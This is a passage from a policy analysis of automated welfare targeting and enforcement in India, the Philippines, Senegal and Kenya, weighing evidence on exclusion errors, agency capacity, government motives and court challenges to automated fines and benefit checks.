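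The auditors also compared the pension rolls with a 2014 household survey and classified 16 percent of the traceable households as ineligible. This figure shares some of Samagra Vedika's weaknesses, because it comes from joining databases and relies on unverified survey answers. In the same audit, even a pensioner's own statement was not always enough to establish that the state should stop paying. The auditors interviewed 480 pensioners and concluded from their answers that 32 did not qualify. The government confirmed 15 of these cases and was still looking into six, but it found the other 11 pensioners eligible. Some of their circumstances may have changed since the interviews.

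Ineligible people also held ration cards. In a report published in March 2026, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India identified 58,225 such households, most of which appeared as income-tax payers in another government database. Over two years, they had received rice subsidised by 1.24 billion rupees. The state had used Samagra Vedika for food rations since 2016, so if the auditors' matches are right, the state was missing wealthy households while refusing poor ones. The department replied that it would verify the cases in the field before deleting any cards, as the Supreme Court had wanted it to do for the earlier deletions.

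These audits support the government's claim that officials let in many people who did not qualify, but they do not measure how many eligible people the same officials turned away. Without that number, nobody can say whether Samagra Vedika raised or lowered exclusion error overall.

### Harm and intent

There is strong evidence that Samagra Vedika and Family ID harmed eligible people, but much weaker evidence that the governments intended this or cared mainly about the money. Telangana boasted of the large sums it had saved by removing claimants, and Posidex advertised savings of a few billion rupees a year for each state. Amnesty International notes that the state's presentation on Samagra Vedika to the World Bank began with the money saved from leakage and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. This shows what the state thought would impress a lender, but a government that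 sincerely wanted to stop fraud might have made the same presentation.

Telangana's pension records complicate the charge further. Over three years, the state paid 11.75 billion rupees to 202,294 people whom its own department had identified for exclusion, and about 180,000 of them were still receiving pensions in March 2021. A government determined to cut spending could have started by removing them. But the state also stopped paying newly approved pensioners in September 2019 and kept 98,987 eligible people waiting, citing the budget. Telangana was evidently willing to save money at the expense of people with valid claims, but in this case it did so by closing the scheme to newcomers.

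A government that wanted to pay everyone who qualified, but had unreliable registers and too few inspectors, could have made many of the same mistakes. The threshold the state set and the weight it gave to wrongful refusals would be better evidence of its priorities, but it has published neither.

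## The view that automation depends on existing capacity

Several scholars of development think software multiplies the capacity an agency already has but can't replace missing capacity. So they expect automation to go wrong often in weak agencies, even when nobody intends to cut off eligible families.

A hypothetical example shows how this view differs from the idea that software replaces missing capacity. Suppose one welfare office corrects 1,000 wrong records a month, another corrects 100, and both buy the same software. If the software did the work of missing staff, it might add 500 corrections a month in each office, and the weaker one would correct six times as many records as before. If it only made existing staff 50 percent more productive, the stronger office would gain 500 corrections but the weaker one would gain 50, and the gap between them would grow from 900 to 1,350.

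### Why weak agencies may gain less

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why public-sector reforms fail, argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that governments often copy the form of an institution that works elsewhere without reproducing its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that gain protection by looking like dangerous ones. For example, a welfare department might open an online appeals portal but give nobody the authority to reverse a decision. The department can still benefit, because lenders and ministers can see a new portal much more easily than they can see whether appeals succeed.

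They also warn against "premature load bearing", or giving a weak organisation demanding tasks before it can handle them. Staff who cannot follow the official procedure improvise their own, and the agency can end up weaker. Automation can add to the load as well as reduce it. An office often buys software because it has too few inspectors, but if the software flags 500,000 households, staff have to check each one.

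Richard Heeks, who researches information systems in developing countries, attributes the failure of these systems to the gap between their design and local reality. Designers assume, for example, that an office has accurate records, reliable electricity and clerks with time to type. Heeks compares the design with the actual office on seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money. An assessor scores each gap from 0 to 10, and a higher total means a greater risk of failure. Designers can reduce the risk by changing the office or making the design less ambitious.

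In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), Heeks estimated that 35 percent of such projects failed totally, meaning governments never put them into use or abandoned them immediately. Another 50 percent failed partially, missing major goals or causing serious unwanted results, and 15 percent succeeded. These were rough estimates from limited evidence about projects that are now more than 20 years old, so they should not be used as a failure rate for today's systems.

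Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argues in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology amplifies what people already intend and are able to do. A fingerprint reader can therefore speed up payments in one department and refusals in another, depending on what each intends, which fits the contrast between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. But the amplification thesis is hard to refute if its supporters judge capacity only afterwards, since they can then attribute any result to a hidden strength or weakness. A fair test needs an agency whose starting position is known and whose results several people have measured over many years.

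### A good list that aged

The Philippines comes close to providing one. Its main welfare programme, the Pantawid Pamilyang Pilipino Program (4Ps), pays cash to poor households with children or pregnant women if they meet conditions such as school attendance and health checks. It began in 2007, after what the Global Delivery Initiative's *Boosting human capital in the Philippines* (2021) describes as a long period of weak governance and political instability. The programme grew from 6,000 households to 4.4 million by 2014.

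The welfare department chose the families from Listahanan, a national register of households. Interviewers went from home to home, and a proxy means test then predicted each household's income. The first round of interviews, mostly in 2009 and 2010, covered 10.9 million households, of which 5.2 million were classified as poor.

The early results were very good. Robles (2022), in *WB says only 60% of 4Ps recipients in 2020 were among the poorest*, reports a World Bank economist's figures for 2009 and 2020. *Pantawid Pamilya 2017 Assessment*, a World Bank note by Acosta, Avalos and Zapanta, gives figures from national household surveys for the years between.

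| Year | Recipients who were in the poorest 40% | Eligible poor households that received 4Ps |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | almost 92% | no data |
| 2013 | 82% | 58% |
| 2015 | 77% | 59% |
| 2017 | 77% | 49% |
| 2020 | slightly over 60% | no data |

A lottery would give 40 percent of the places to the poorest 40 percent of the population, so the list did better than a lottery by about 52 percentage points in 2009 and by only about 20 in 2020. The surveys used different questionnaires, so small changes between years may mean little, but a fall of more than 30 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

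Acosta and colleagues mainly blame the outdated list. A couple who married in 2012 could not appear in a register compiled in 2010, and a family that lost its income in 2013 kept its old record. But the department had a newer list from a second sweep, completed in 2015, that covered 15.1 million households. It stopped enrolling new families in 2016, even though the sweep had found many who were eligible. Until December 2018 it also had no policy for replacing families who left, for example when their youngest child finished school.

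The second list also used a better formula. *Is the 4Ps Targeting and Reaching the "Right" Beneficiaries?* (Albert, Orbeta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the expected exclusion error fell from 31–35 percent in the first version to 7–19 percent in the second. The expected share of selected households that were not poor fell from 22–25 percent to 11–13 percent. The programme's results still got worse, because the department did not use the new list to change who was paid. This is good evidence that software depends on the organisation around it, although a decision to stop enrolment may reflect politics or budgets as much as a lack of staff.

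### Conflicting measures of accuracy

The 2024 study gives a more favourable picture. Albert and colleagues work at the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government research institute that the law requires to check the list. Their abstract says that 71.9 percent of recipients came from the poorest three tenths of the population. This figure is not comparable with the one for 2020, when only about 60 percent came from the poorest four tenths, so the two don't establish the large improvement they seem to show. The 71.9 percent is also doubtful in itself.

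The study contains two sets of results:

| Recipients in the poorest three tenths | Abstract and summary | Detailed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 71.9% | 66.6% |
| Cities | 69.2% | 40.6% |
| Countryside | 74.6% | 71.2% |

The results in the detailed tables are consistent with each other. Other tables in the study imply that about 15 percent of the sample was urban, and weighting the urban and rural figures accordingly gives 66.6 percent. PIDS reports that Albert also cited about 40 percent for cities and 70 percent for the countryside at a forum in May 2025. The lower national figure is therefore more likely to be right. According to the same table, about 78 percent of recipients were in the poorest 40 percent, which is still well above the World Bank's figure for 2020.

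Part of the difference may come from how the researchers decided who was poor. They ranked families by predicted income for the urban and rural figures, and probably for the national figure too, since it closely matches the other two. They did not have the department's formula, so they built their own from similar traits. Both formulas would classify a family with a weak roof and no toilet as poor, even if a relative pays its bills, so the two can agree and both be wrong. When Albert and colleagues tested their main formula on a 2015 survey that recorded actual incomes, it missed 65 percent of poor households.

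The sample probably also made the list look more accurate than it was. Interviewers replaced 30.7 percent of the households they set out to visit, often because the family had moved away, and families who move are likely to be among those whose circumstances have changed most. Timing matters too, because the World Bank's last figure comes from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted many people's incomes. The studies do not show whether accuracy recovered after 2020.

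The same survey gives more direct evidence of ageing. Households' type of toilet in 2024 matched their records from the first sweep in only 54 percent of cases, and their water source matched in 70 percent. The original formula used both traits to predict income, so many families' old scores no longer described their homes. Some of these mismatches are recording errors, but in others the family has a better toilet than it had 15 years ago.

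The lists are less accurate in cities than in the countryside. This doesn't fit a simple version of the capacity argument, because city governments usually have more staff and money than rural ones. Albert and colleagues attribute the lower urban accuracy to unstable incomes, complicated households and large differences in wealth within cities. City dwellers also move more often. An agency in a city may need considerably more capacity to keep the same kind of list accurate.

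### Recipients missing from the list

Government auditors found a different problem, Rappler reports. For its 2022 audit, the Commission on Audit sampled 4,970 recipients in five regions and could not find 2,991 of them, or 60 percent, in the second Listahanan. The auditors warned that a substantial amount of money might be going to undeserving families. They suspected that programme staff had assessed some families independently of the list.

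Some of that 60 percent of recipients may have been eligible. Many had probably joined through the first list, since enrolment stopped soon after the second sweep. That sweep covered only about three quarters of the country's households, so it could have missed poor families that the first had found. Differences in spelling could also have prevented a match. The department had released a third list in 2022, and it is unclear why the auditors received the second. Their result is stronger evidence of poor record-keeping than of payments to better-off families.

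The auditors also found duplicate names among 229 recipients in 2020 and 139 in 2021, with payments totalling 7 million pesos. That is a tiny amount for a programme with a budget of 89.4 billion pesos in 2018. But finding duplicates is among the easiest tasks to automate, and the auditors had reported the same problem in previous years.

### Families who escaped poverty

Some recipients who are no longer poor were poor when they enrolled. The World Bank's *Philippines overcoming poverty through the conditional cash transfer program* (2025) describes Elena Ortile, who put some of her grant into a small business. By 2024 her eldest child was a mechanical engineer, her second was an air-conditioning technician, and the family had left the programme. A survey taken shortly before they left might have counted them as wrongly included, although they were correctly listed when they enrolled and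 the programme may have helped them.

Poverty has also fallen nationally. *Government moves to protect 6.5 million Pinoys lifted from poverty* (Flores, 2026) reports the government's promise to stop 6.5 million people from becoming poor again. But a general rise in incomes cannot explain the figures in the first table, because the poorest 40 percent is a relative group, which recipients leave only by overtaking other families. If every household's income rose by a tenth, the same families would still be in the group.

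Some families surely rose, especially as their children grew up and found work, but the grant alone was probably too small to lift many of them that far. In 2017 recipients reported receiving an average of 5,500 pesos over six months, about 7 percent of their household income of 83,000 pesos. Other households had an average income of 150,000 pesos. Nobody has measured how much of the decline came from families who rose and how much from families who should never have been on the list.

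Whether a better-off recipient was enrolled by mistake or has since escaped poverty makes little difference to a family still waiting for help. When a recipient escapes poverty, an agency with a current list can offer the place to someone else. The Philippine department left many such places with the same recipients or didn't refill them, and the share of eligible poor households it reached fell from 59 to 49 percent in two years. Upward mobility is a good reason not to count every better-off recipient as an error, but it also makes a list go out of date faster.

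### Building capacity by using the tool

Supporters of automation can reply that agencies become more capable by running these systems, so they shouldn't wait until they have the capacity. Listahanan's early history supports this argument. The welfare department had only just begun its internal reforms in 2007. Velarde recounts that a World Bank grant paid for foreign specialists to help design the system and was also meant to strengthen the department's own staff. The designers kept the first formula simple so that the department could manage the work. In Heeks's terms, they narrowed the gap between the design and the department by adapting the design.

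The department then ran a larger second sweep with a better formula. In 2018 the government used Listahanan to choose 10 million households for cash payments to offset price rises from a tax reform, and by 2019, 59 national programmes were using it. A 2019 law requires the department to reassess recipients every three years and PIDS to study the list's accuracy. Without a list, researchers and auditors would have had much less to check.

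This history is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that software cannot help a weak agency. The department produced an accurate list within a few years of starting, and even the 2020 results were better than random selection. But it relied on foreign money and expertise as well as software, and it became better at compiling lists than at keeping them current. When PIDS surveyed households in 2024, the newest Listahanan data were about five years old. The list's spread to 59 programmes also resembles the overloading that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock warn about. The subsidised health insurance scheme uses the same list, so a family that one sweep missed could lose access to insurance as well as cash.

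### The replacement for Listahanan

The government is now replacing Listahanan with the Community-Based Monitoring System, a register run by the national statistics agency. Listahanan's designers had considered community-based data in 2007 but found them too old, sparse and inconsistent. At the May 2025 forum, a statistics official said that the 2024 version would take over and that checks against the national identity number would confirm recipients' identities. Those checks would not show whether a recipient was still poor.

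The welfare department is also building its own register, iRegistro, which would share updates between programmes, and it has begun testing a way for recipients to correct their details online. Jimmy Francis Schuck, who directs the department's targeting office, told the forum that information can become outdated as soon as the interviewer leaves, because someone may change jobs the next day. Online updates could help, but a family has little reason to report a pay rise that might end its grant, so the department would still need staff to find such changes and act on them.

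*Lista base sa CBMS wa pa ma enrol sa 4Ps* (Palaubsanon and Tapic, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the new register had identified 57,015 households in Cebu and Bohol as possible recipients, but officials still had to check them before any could join. The department posted the names in village halls and other public places, asked families for documents such as birth certificates and school records, and began checking their finances and whether they had children in school. It also invited the public to report people who did not qualify. These checks should catch some of the register's errors, provided that officials can finish them before the data go out of date again.

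DWIZ News' *BENEPISYARYO NG 4PS, BABAWASAN NG DSWD* reported in July 2026 that the department would lower the programme's target from 4.4 million families to 3.5 million in 2027. The department cited lower poverty in 2023 data and denied that a budget cut was the reason. With 900,000 fewer places, the programme could reach a smaller share of poor families even if the new register is more accurate.

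## Why governments automate benefits and enforcement

Governments usually say they automate to improve services or stop fraud. A minister who wanted to cut spending or reward a supplier would have little reason to admit it. A system's design is often better evidence of a government's motives than its stated reasons, because the design reflects decisions about what the software would check, who could overrule it and what would happen to people who objected.

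| Motive | Trace it should leave | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing backlogs | Targets for the number or speed of decisions | INSS, in Brazil, set a target for automatic decisions |
| Cutting spending | Savings targets, and no easy way to appeal | Telangana advertised how much it had saved by removing claimants |
| Bypassing corrupt officials | A check that takes a task away from the people who were stealing | Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh stopped field assistants from collecting other people's wages |
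| Raising revenue | More effort to charge people who can pay than to protect those who can't | Kenya chose to make its health insurance formula classify the rich correctly first |
| Lenders' conditions | A loan document that releases money only once the system exists | The closest case is the World Bank grant that helped the Philippines design Listahanan |
| Vendors' sales | A contract that pays for each check or fine, or software the government cannot inspect | Posidex advertised the savings a state could expect |
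| Credit for modernising | A launch or law that names a technology without saying what it will do | India's new job guarantee law provides for AI |
| Political control | Records of party loyalty, and local power to stop payments | Critics accuse Andhra Pradesh's village volunteers of this |

Most governments have several of these motives at once, and different motives can lead to the same choices. An office might have no appeals process because it wants to save money or because it has nobody to hear appeals. A target for quick decisions could reflect a wish to clear a backlog or to cut spending, since refusing claims reduces a backlog as fast as granting them. An agency that only wanted to clear its backlog could let software approve the easy claims and leave every refusal to an official.

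The evidence is thinnest for the influence of lenders and vendors. The IMF and the World Bank have long recommended that tax agencies use risk scores to choose whom to audit, according to *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022). But neither this advice nor the Philippine grant amounts to a requirement to automate. In a press release published on editorji, *Realtime Biometrics Launches Aadhaar-Enabled face recognition & fingerprint Biometric Attendance System* (2026), an Indian company warned public offices that paper attendance registers led to "significant public money losses" and offered its own system as the answer. The release shows how a vendor describes the problem to governments, but not whether any office bought the system for that reason.

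### India's rural job guarantee

India's rural job guarantee, which Andhra Pradesh used for its smartcard reform, has since been automated on a much larger scale. In 2021 the central government introduced an attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS). The Ministry of Rural Development told parliament that states had to record attendance at each worksite with two time-stamped, geotagged photographs. According to Informatics' *Appscape October 2025* (2025), supervisors take the photographs, which should make it harder to mark absent workers as present or alter the records later.

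The app fills a gap in the smartcard reform, which could confirm who collected a wage but not whether that person had worked. But it also made proof that someone had worked depend on a phone connection. The Quint's *VB-GRAM G*, an opinion piece by two staff members of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, recounts that in April 2025 a parliamentary committee raised serious concerns about the app's reliability. The piece adds that poor rural networks and technical faults had delayed some workers' wages and left others unpaid.

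The government responded by giving digital checks a firmer legal basis. In December 2025 the president approved a law to replace the job guarantee, the Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, or VB-G RAM G. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary, worksites must record attendance through biometric authentication and digital registers, and a national platform must track every project. The Quint reports that the law also provides for AI in planning, audits and detecting fraud risks, but gives little indication of where officials will use it. This looks partly like a wish to appear modern, because a legislature with a particular problem in mind could have named the task. It may also be ordinary drafting, which leaves the details to later rules.

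The law took effect on 1 July 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the government's own guide, explains that supervisors will normally record attendance by face authentication, with an exception process for poor connections, faulty devices and other genuine problems. Existing job cards stay valid until the government issues new ones, but only for workers who have completed an electronic identity check. The exception process counts against the theory that the government simply wanted to exclude people. How well it protects workers will depend on whether supervisors can use it quickly, since a labourer whose face fails to match needs an answer before work starts.

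The law's financing most clearly suggests a wish to control spending. The old guarantee obliged the central government to provide more money when more people asked for work. The new one sets an allocation for each state in advance, and the state pays for anything above it. According to Rediff's *VB-G RAM G Act to replace MGNREGA* (2026), the central government used to pay all the wages but will now share costs 60:40 with most states. A state therefore saves money when a day's work goes unrecorded, which gives its officials less reason to fix a faulty attendance check. However, the law also raises the guarantee from 100 days of work a year to 125, which a government that only wanted to spend less would be unlikely to do. The increase would cost little if the allocations were too small to pay for the extra days.

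LibTech India, a group of academics and activists who have studied the job guarantee for 15 years, doubts that corruption was the main concern either. In The Siasat Daily's *No new anti-graft measures in VB-G RAM G*, the group argues that the old law already provided for social audits to catch theft, in which local people check official records and discuss them at a public hearing. Governments had routinely underfunded these audits. A government that mainly wanted to stop theft could have started by funding them. The government replies that the new law lets it investigate complaints and suspend funds where it finds serious irregularities.

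LibTech India also warns of "dashboard governance", in which even well-meaning officials exclude workers to improve their figures. Suppose a district has to show that 95 percent of its workers have passed the identity check, and 900 of its 1,000 have. It could reach 95 percent by helping 50 more people pass or, with much less work, by deleting 53 of those who haven't.

The government tightened attendance checks again in the first months of the new scheme. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) reports that the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched an upgraded version of the app on 23 October 2026 to stop fake attendance. Andhra Jyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026) describes the upgrade as a move to AI-based verification. After five years of the app and nearly four months of the new law, the ministry evidently still considered fake attendance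 a problem. We can't tell from the announcement whether theft has fallen or how many people worked without getting paid.

### Andhra Pradesh's village volunteers

A ruling party can also use welfare data to reward supporters and punish opponents. Critics say this happened in Andhra Pradesh under the YSR Congress Party, which lost power in 2024, long after the smartcard trial. IBTimes UK's *Manipulated and Betrayed* reports that the state government hired about 260,000 volunteers to take over welfare distribution from elected village councils. Each volunteer received 5,000 rupees a month and had access to the personal data of the 50 households they were responsible for. Together, the volunteers could cover 13 million households.

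The allegation is that volunteers recorded or predicted how people would vote, and that the government then cut off suspected opponents. In the village of Garapadu, residents told the council head, Meda Ramana, that their benefits had stopped. She first assumed it was a data entry error. She and her husband then went through the list and concluded that every excluded family supported the rival Telugu Desam Party. Her husband worked for that party, so they were not neutral, but they were well placed to know their neighbours' politics.

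In 2022, 27 women from Garapadu sued in the state's High Court, accusing the volunteers of stopping their benefits for political reasons. The court held that the volunteers had acted illegally and ordered the state to restore the benefits. The ruling does not establish that the party profiled voters across the state, or that software selected the women. A lawyer, G. Arun Showri, says that more than 100 similar complaints reveal a pattern, but complaints alone do not prove one.

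A fair test would compare households with similar incomes and property to see how often supporters of each party lost benefits. If the volunteers were only enforcing the rules, the two rates should be about the same. The test would also need to cover villages where nobody complained, because 100 complaints among millions of households could come from a statewide policy or from a few dozen partisan volunteers.

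The case also weakens the hope that automation will take power away from local officials. A fingerprint reader held by a bank agent limits what a field assistant can steal, but a database used by 260,000 people hired by the ruling party's government gives each of them more information about their neighbours, and apparently let some of them stop a payment. To exert political control, a government needs both the data and people who have the discretion to misuse it.

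### Tax assessments and audits in Senegal

The main motive for automating taxes is usually easier to identify. In the areas of Dakar, Senegal, that researchers studied, only about 15 percent of property owners were on the tax register, and 9 percent paid. Few people reported sales or rents, so the government did not know what most buildings were worth. Officials therefore visited each property and estimated its value.

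Between 2021 and 2023 the tax administration tested a formula against these estimates during its first digital property census. For the test, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026, *Discretion versus algorithms*) randomly assigned 94 small neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to two methods. Officials estimated the values in half of the neighbourhoods, while in the other half a formula calculated them from satellite data and features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also tried a formula that used only a property's location and built area, which they could collect remotely. They then compared all three methods with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

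The formula reduced the average gap between the assessed and professional values by 45 percent when it used officials' data, and by 56 percent when it was fully remote. The remote version did better because officials sometimes entered features wrongly. It also made the tax fairer. Officials undervalued expensive buildings so much that the most valuable fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7 percent, while the cheapest fifth faced 3.8 percent. With the remote formula, the rate for the most valuable fifth rose to 6.6 percent, closer to the 8.6 percent that the law implies.

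The evidence suggests that officials set low values out of ignorance rather than because of bribery. They also undervalued expensive buildings when the researchers showed them photographs, and nobody could gain from a wrong answer there. Officials were less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest properties, so Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overcharging poor owners could leave the cheapest fifth to officials and use the remote formula for the rest. The researchers used professional valuations both to build the formulas and to judge them, which could have made the formulas look more accurate than they were, but the formulas still did better on properties kept out of the calibration.

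A second experiment with the same tax administration had nearly the opposite result. Until 2018, inspectors chose every firm they audited. The researchers then built a risk score from discrepancies, such as a firm declaring fewer imports than customs had recorded, and anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. For full audits at a firm's premises, tax units chose half the cases and the other half came from the score. For audits from the office, each inspector chose 45 percent of the cases, another 45 percent came from the score, and the rest were drawn at random.

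Inspectors chose audits better than the score did. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the score recommended than those they chose themselves, and that the recommended audits detected 47 percent less evasion. The recommended audits also cost more relative to the evasion they found and did not reduce corruption. The size of the gap in detected evasion is uncertain. Another version from the same year puts it at 89 percent, and the preliminary paper found similar evasion rates under both methods. A World Bank team has since reproduced the results of the version with the 47 percent figure.

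Some of the gap may reflect effort, since inspectors knew which cases they had picked themselves and could work harder on those. Lack of data also mattered. The tax administration had outside information, such as customs records or government contracts, on only about 28 percent of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, the score was better than inspectors at finding evasion among firms with such data and worse among firms without it. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have only moderately increased the evasion detected.

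Officials in Dakar had to value buildings that they knew little about but that a satellite could measure. Inspectors had to find income that firms were hiding, and they often knew things about those firms that were not in any database. Both experiments took place in the same country under the same tax administration, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task and the data than with the government's overall capacity.

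### Bogus firms in India

Software that finds the right targets may still not raise more revenue. A value-added tax lets a firm subtract the tax it paid on its purchases, so a dishonest firm can lower its bill with a false invoice from a supplier that exists only on paper. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2019), in *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning*, cite media estimates that these bogus suppliers cost Delhi about $300 million a year. The city had too few inspectors to visit every suspicious address, so the researchers trained a model on tax returns to identify which ones inspectors should visit first.

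*Who's bogus?* (2018) explains that the tax department knew which firms it had caught, but not whether the others were honest or undiscovered. A model trained to treat every uncaught firm as honest may fail to detect the kinds of fraud that inspectors have always missed.

*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later field test in an Indian state, where inspectors visited firms that such a model had flagged, except for a random group left uninspected for comparison. The model was accurate, in that many of the flagged firms did not exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The researchers attribute this to selection bias, meaning that the firms in the study were not typical, and to the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's normal procedures.

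This strongly supports the view that automation depends on existing capacity. Identifying a firm that exists only on paper does not recover any money until someone cancels its registration and pursues the firms that used its invoices. By then the owner may have set up another one.

### Automated traffic fines

Traffic cameras can automate more of enforcement than a tax model can, because the software that detects an offence can also issue the fine. In Metro Manila, the Philippine capital region, several cities and the regional traffic authority adopted a no-contact policy. Cameras recorded offences, and the registered owner received the penalty. A transport group and other petitioners argued that the law required officers to stop drivers in person and hold the driver responsible. They also objected that fines could pile up before an owner knew about the first one.

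The Supreme Court of the Philippines suspended the policy in August 2022, according to its *Media Briefer* (2022). In May 2025 it let the regional authority resume on major roads but kept the cities' own programmes suspended, according to Manila Bulletin's *SC lifts restraining order vs MMDA's No-Contact Apprehension Policy for traffic violations* (2025). PortCalls' *MMDA resumes no contact apprehension policy on main roads* reports that the authority recorded 1,112 violations on the first day back, compared with more than 3,900 a week earlier, when the policy was still suspended. Two days of data are weak evidence that drivers became more careful, but if they did, the policy would suit a government that wants safer roads better than one that wants revenue from fines.

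On 9 July 2026 the court dismissed the petitions without deciding whether the original rules were valid. Top Gear Philippines' *The Supreme Court has dismissed petitions challenging NCAP* explains that a new traffic code had made the dispute moot. The code includes boards that hear objections, time limits for settling a notice, uniform fines and privacy safeguards. The court did not rule out new challenges to the revised system.

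Kenya's courts moved faster against a system launched in 2026 by the National Transport and Safety Authority, which used cameras to detect offences such as speeding and fined motorists by text message. HapaKenya's *High Court Stops the NTSA Instant Fine System Amid Constitutional Concerns* (2026) reports that drivers had seven days to pay through KCB Bank, a commercial lender. The bank's role does not by itself show a commercial motive, since a government has to collect fines somehow. A contract that gave a company a share of every fine would be much stronger evidence, because the company would profit from false detections as well as true ones.

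A lawyer and a civil society group challenged the fines on 10 March, arguing that the authority was punishing people without a hearing. JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* (2026) reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the system two days later. The authority launched a new version for minor offences on 1 June, and the judge allowed it to operate. Dawan Africa's *Court orders NTSA to preserve records on instant traffic fines* (2026) reports that he ordered the authority to keep a detailed record of every payment until the court decides the case. That record would make refunds possible if the court finds the fines unlawful.

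### Whether people resist fines more effectively than refusals

Motorists in both countries got a court to suspend the whole system while their cases continued. People who lost benefits in India got slower or narrower relief. In Telangana, some families had gone six years without a ration card when the Supreme Court ordered field checks. The women of Garapadu won their case, but the ruling restored benefits to only 27 people.

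One likely reason is that a car owner can usually afford a lawyer more easily than a widow who peels garlic. Motorists can also more easily see that others share their problem, because thousands of them receive the same text message in the same week, while a family without a ration card may think a clerk made a mistake only in their case.

The timing of payment probably matters as much. Someone who disputes a fine may keep the money while the case continues. Similarly, Senegal's tax procedure gives a company 30 days to answer an inspector's findings, and an appeal can suspend payment for a time. Someone who disputes a refused benefit usually goes without it until the appeal succeeds. Delay therefore helps the person fined and hurts the benefit claimant, even if both have equally good lawyers.

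People who owe money do not seem to object to software itself. Knebelmann and colleagues showed Dakar taxpayers hypothetical bills and found that valuation by formula did not significantly change their willingness to pay. When the researchers explained that the formula made the tax fairer, taxpayers showed a modest preference for it. The lawsuits in Manila and Nairobi were mostly about notice, hearings and who was liable, and a human official could have violated those rights too.

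These cases suggest that people can stop automated fines sooner than automated refusals of benefits, though cameras were issuing fines again in both countries by mid-2026. The cases are few and come from countries with different courts, and motorists' unsuccessful challenges would be easy to miss if they got little attention. A government could give benefit claimants a similar advantage by continuing to pay them until an official had checked the software's decision, though it would lose money on every claimant the software had rightly flagged.

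## Fingerprint checks and food rations in Jharkhand

In Andhra Pradesh, fingerprint checks reduced theft, and people who failed the check could still collect their money. Jharkhand, in eastern India, introduced similar checks for food rations but gave people who failed them almost no other way to collect their grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, who had run the Andhra Pradesh trial, worked with Jharkhand's government to randomise the order in which sub-districts adopted the checks. Their trial is the strongest evidence on whether stricter checks stop theft or turn away people who qualify. But during the same period the state also cancelled many ration cards and cut the grain supply to shops, and economists have published conflicting views on what the supply cuts achieved.

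### How ration dealers steal grain

India's ration system covers about 800 million people, and the standard entitlement is 5 kilograms of grain per person each month. Families collect it from licensed dealers, who served an average of about 300 ration cards each in the districts studied. Until July 2017, Jharkhand sent each dealer enough grain for every card every month, even if some families had not collected their last ration. The dealer could quietly sell whatever was left over.

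Identity fraud means claiming a ration in the name of someone who does not exist or did not collect it. Short measure, or *katauti*, means giving a real customer less grain than is recorded, such as 17 kilograms instead of 20. A fingerprint reader directly hinders only identity fraud. In theory, customers could also use it against short measure by refusing to scan a finger until they had received all their grain. Muralidharan and colleagues leave open whether this works in practice, and a family that needs the food would find it hard to refuse.

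The case for fingerprint checks therefore depends on how much of the theft is identity fraud. In a 2020 article for the website Ideas for India, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi report that surveys from 2001 to 2008 put leakage in Jharkhand at 80 to 85 percent. By early 2017 it had fallen to about 20 percent in the areas that did not yet have fingerprint checks. They credit changes such as computerised records, wider coverage and better public knowledge of what each family was due, none of which made it harder to claim. The trial's survey found that at most 3 percent of ration cards were fake, so there were few left to remove, though dealers could still record sales to real people who had received nothing.

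### The three changes

| Change | Timing | Evidence on its effects | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint checks | About August 2016 in 87 sub-districts, May 2017 in 45 | Comparison of the early and late sub-districts | Yes |
| Cancelling cards not linked to Aadhaar | Mainly 2017 | Survey of households whose cards the state cancelled | No |
| Cutting supplies to match digital records | Everywhere from July 2017, for four months | Comparison of the months before and after, and with goods the state did not cut | No |

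The 132 sub-districts were in 10 districts, and the sample represented 15.1 million people across 17 of the state's 24 districts. The researchers followed 3,840 households over time. As in Andhra Pradesh, they compared the households' answers with official records, in this case records of the grain sent to the shops.

### Fingerprint checks alone

Each shop in the early group received a machine that read fingerprints and recorded sales. Households had to link their ration card to an Aadhaar number, and one member had to scan a finger at every visit. If the scan failed, the shop was supposed to send a one-time password to the customer's phone, but few customers had a reliable phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar.

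The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage, which stayed near 20 percent. They raised the cost of collecting rations by 17 percent, mainly because people made more unsuccessful trips. About 300,000 more people received no ration, most of them in households that had not linked their card. These results are based on random assignment, and both teams accept them.

The fingerprint checks had no effect on leakage in Jharkhand. Muralidharan and colleagues say this is unsurprising because the state was still sending dealers the same amount of grain, but that explanation is incomplete. Official spending did not change in Andhra Pradesh either, yet leakage fell there because workers received more of the money. Jharkhand's dealers could likewise have handed out more grain from the same deliveries, but the checks evidently did not make them do so. Part of the reason is probably that dealers could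 give people less grain than they recorded, which the fingerprint readers could not detect.

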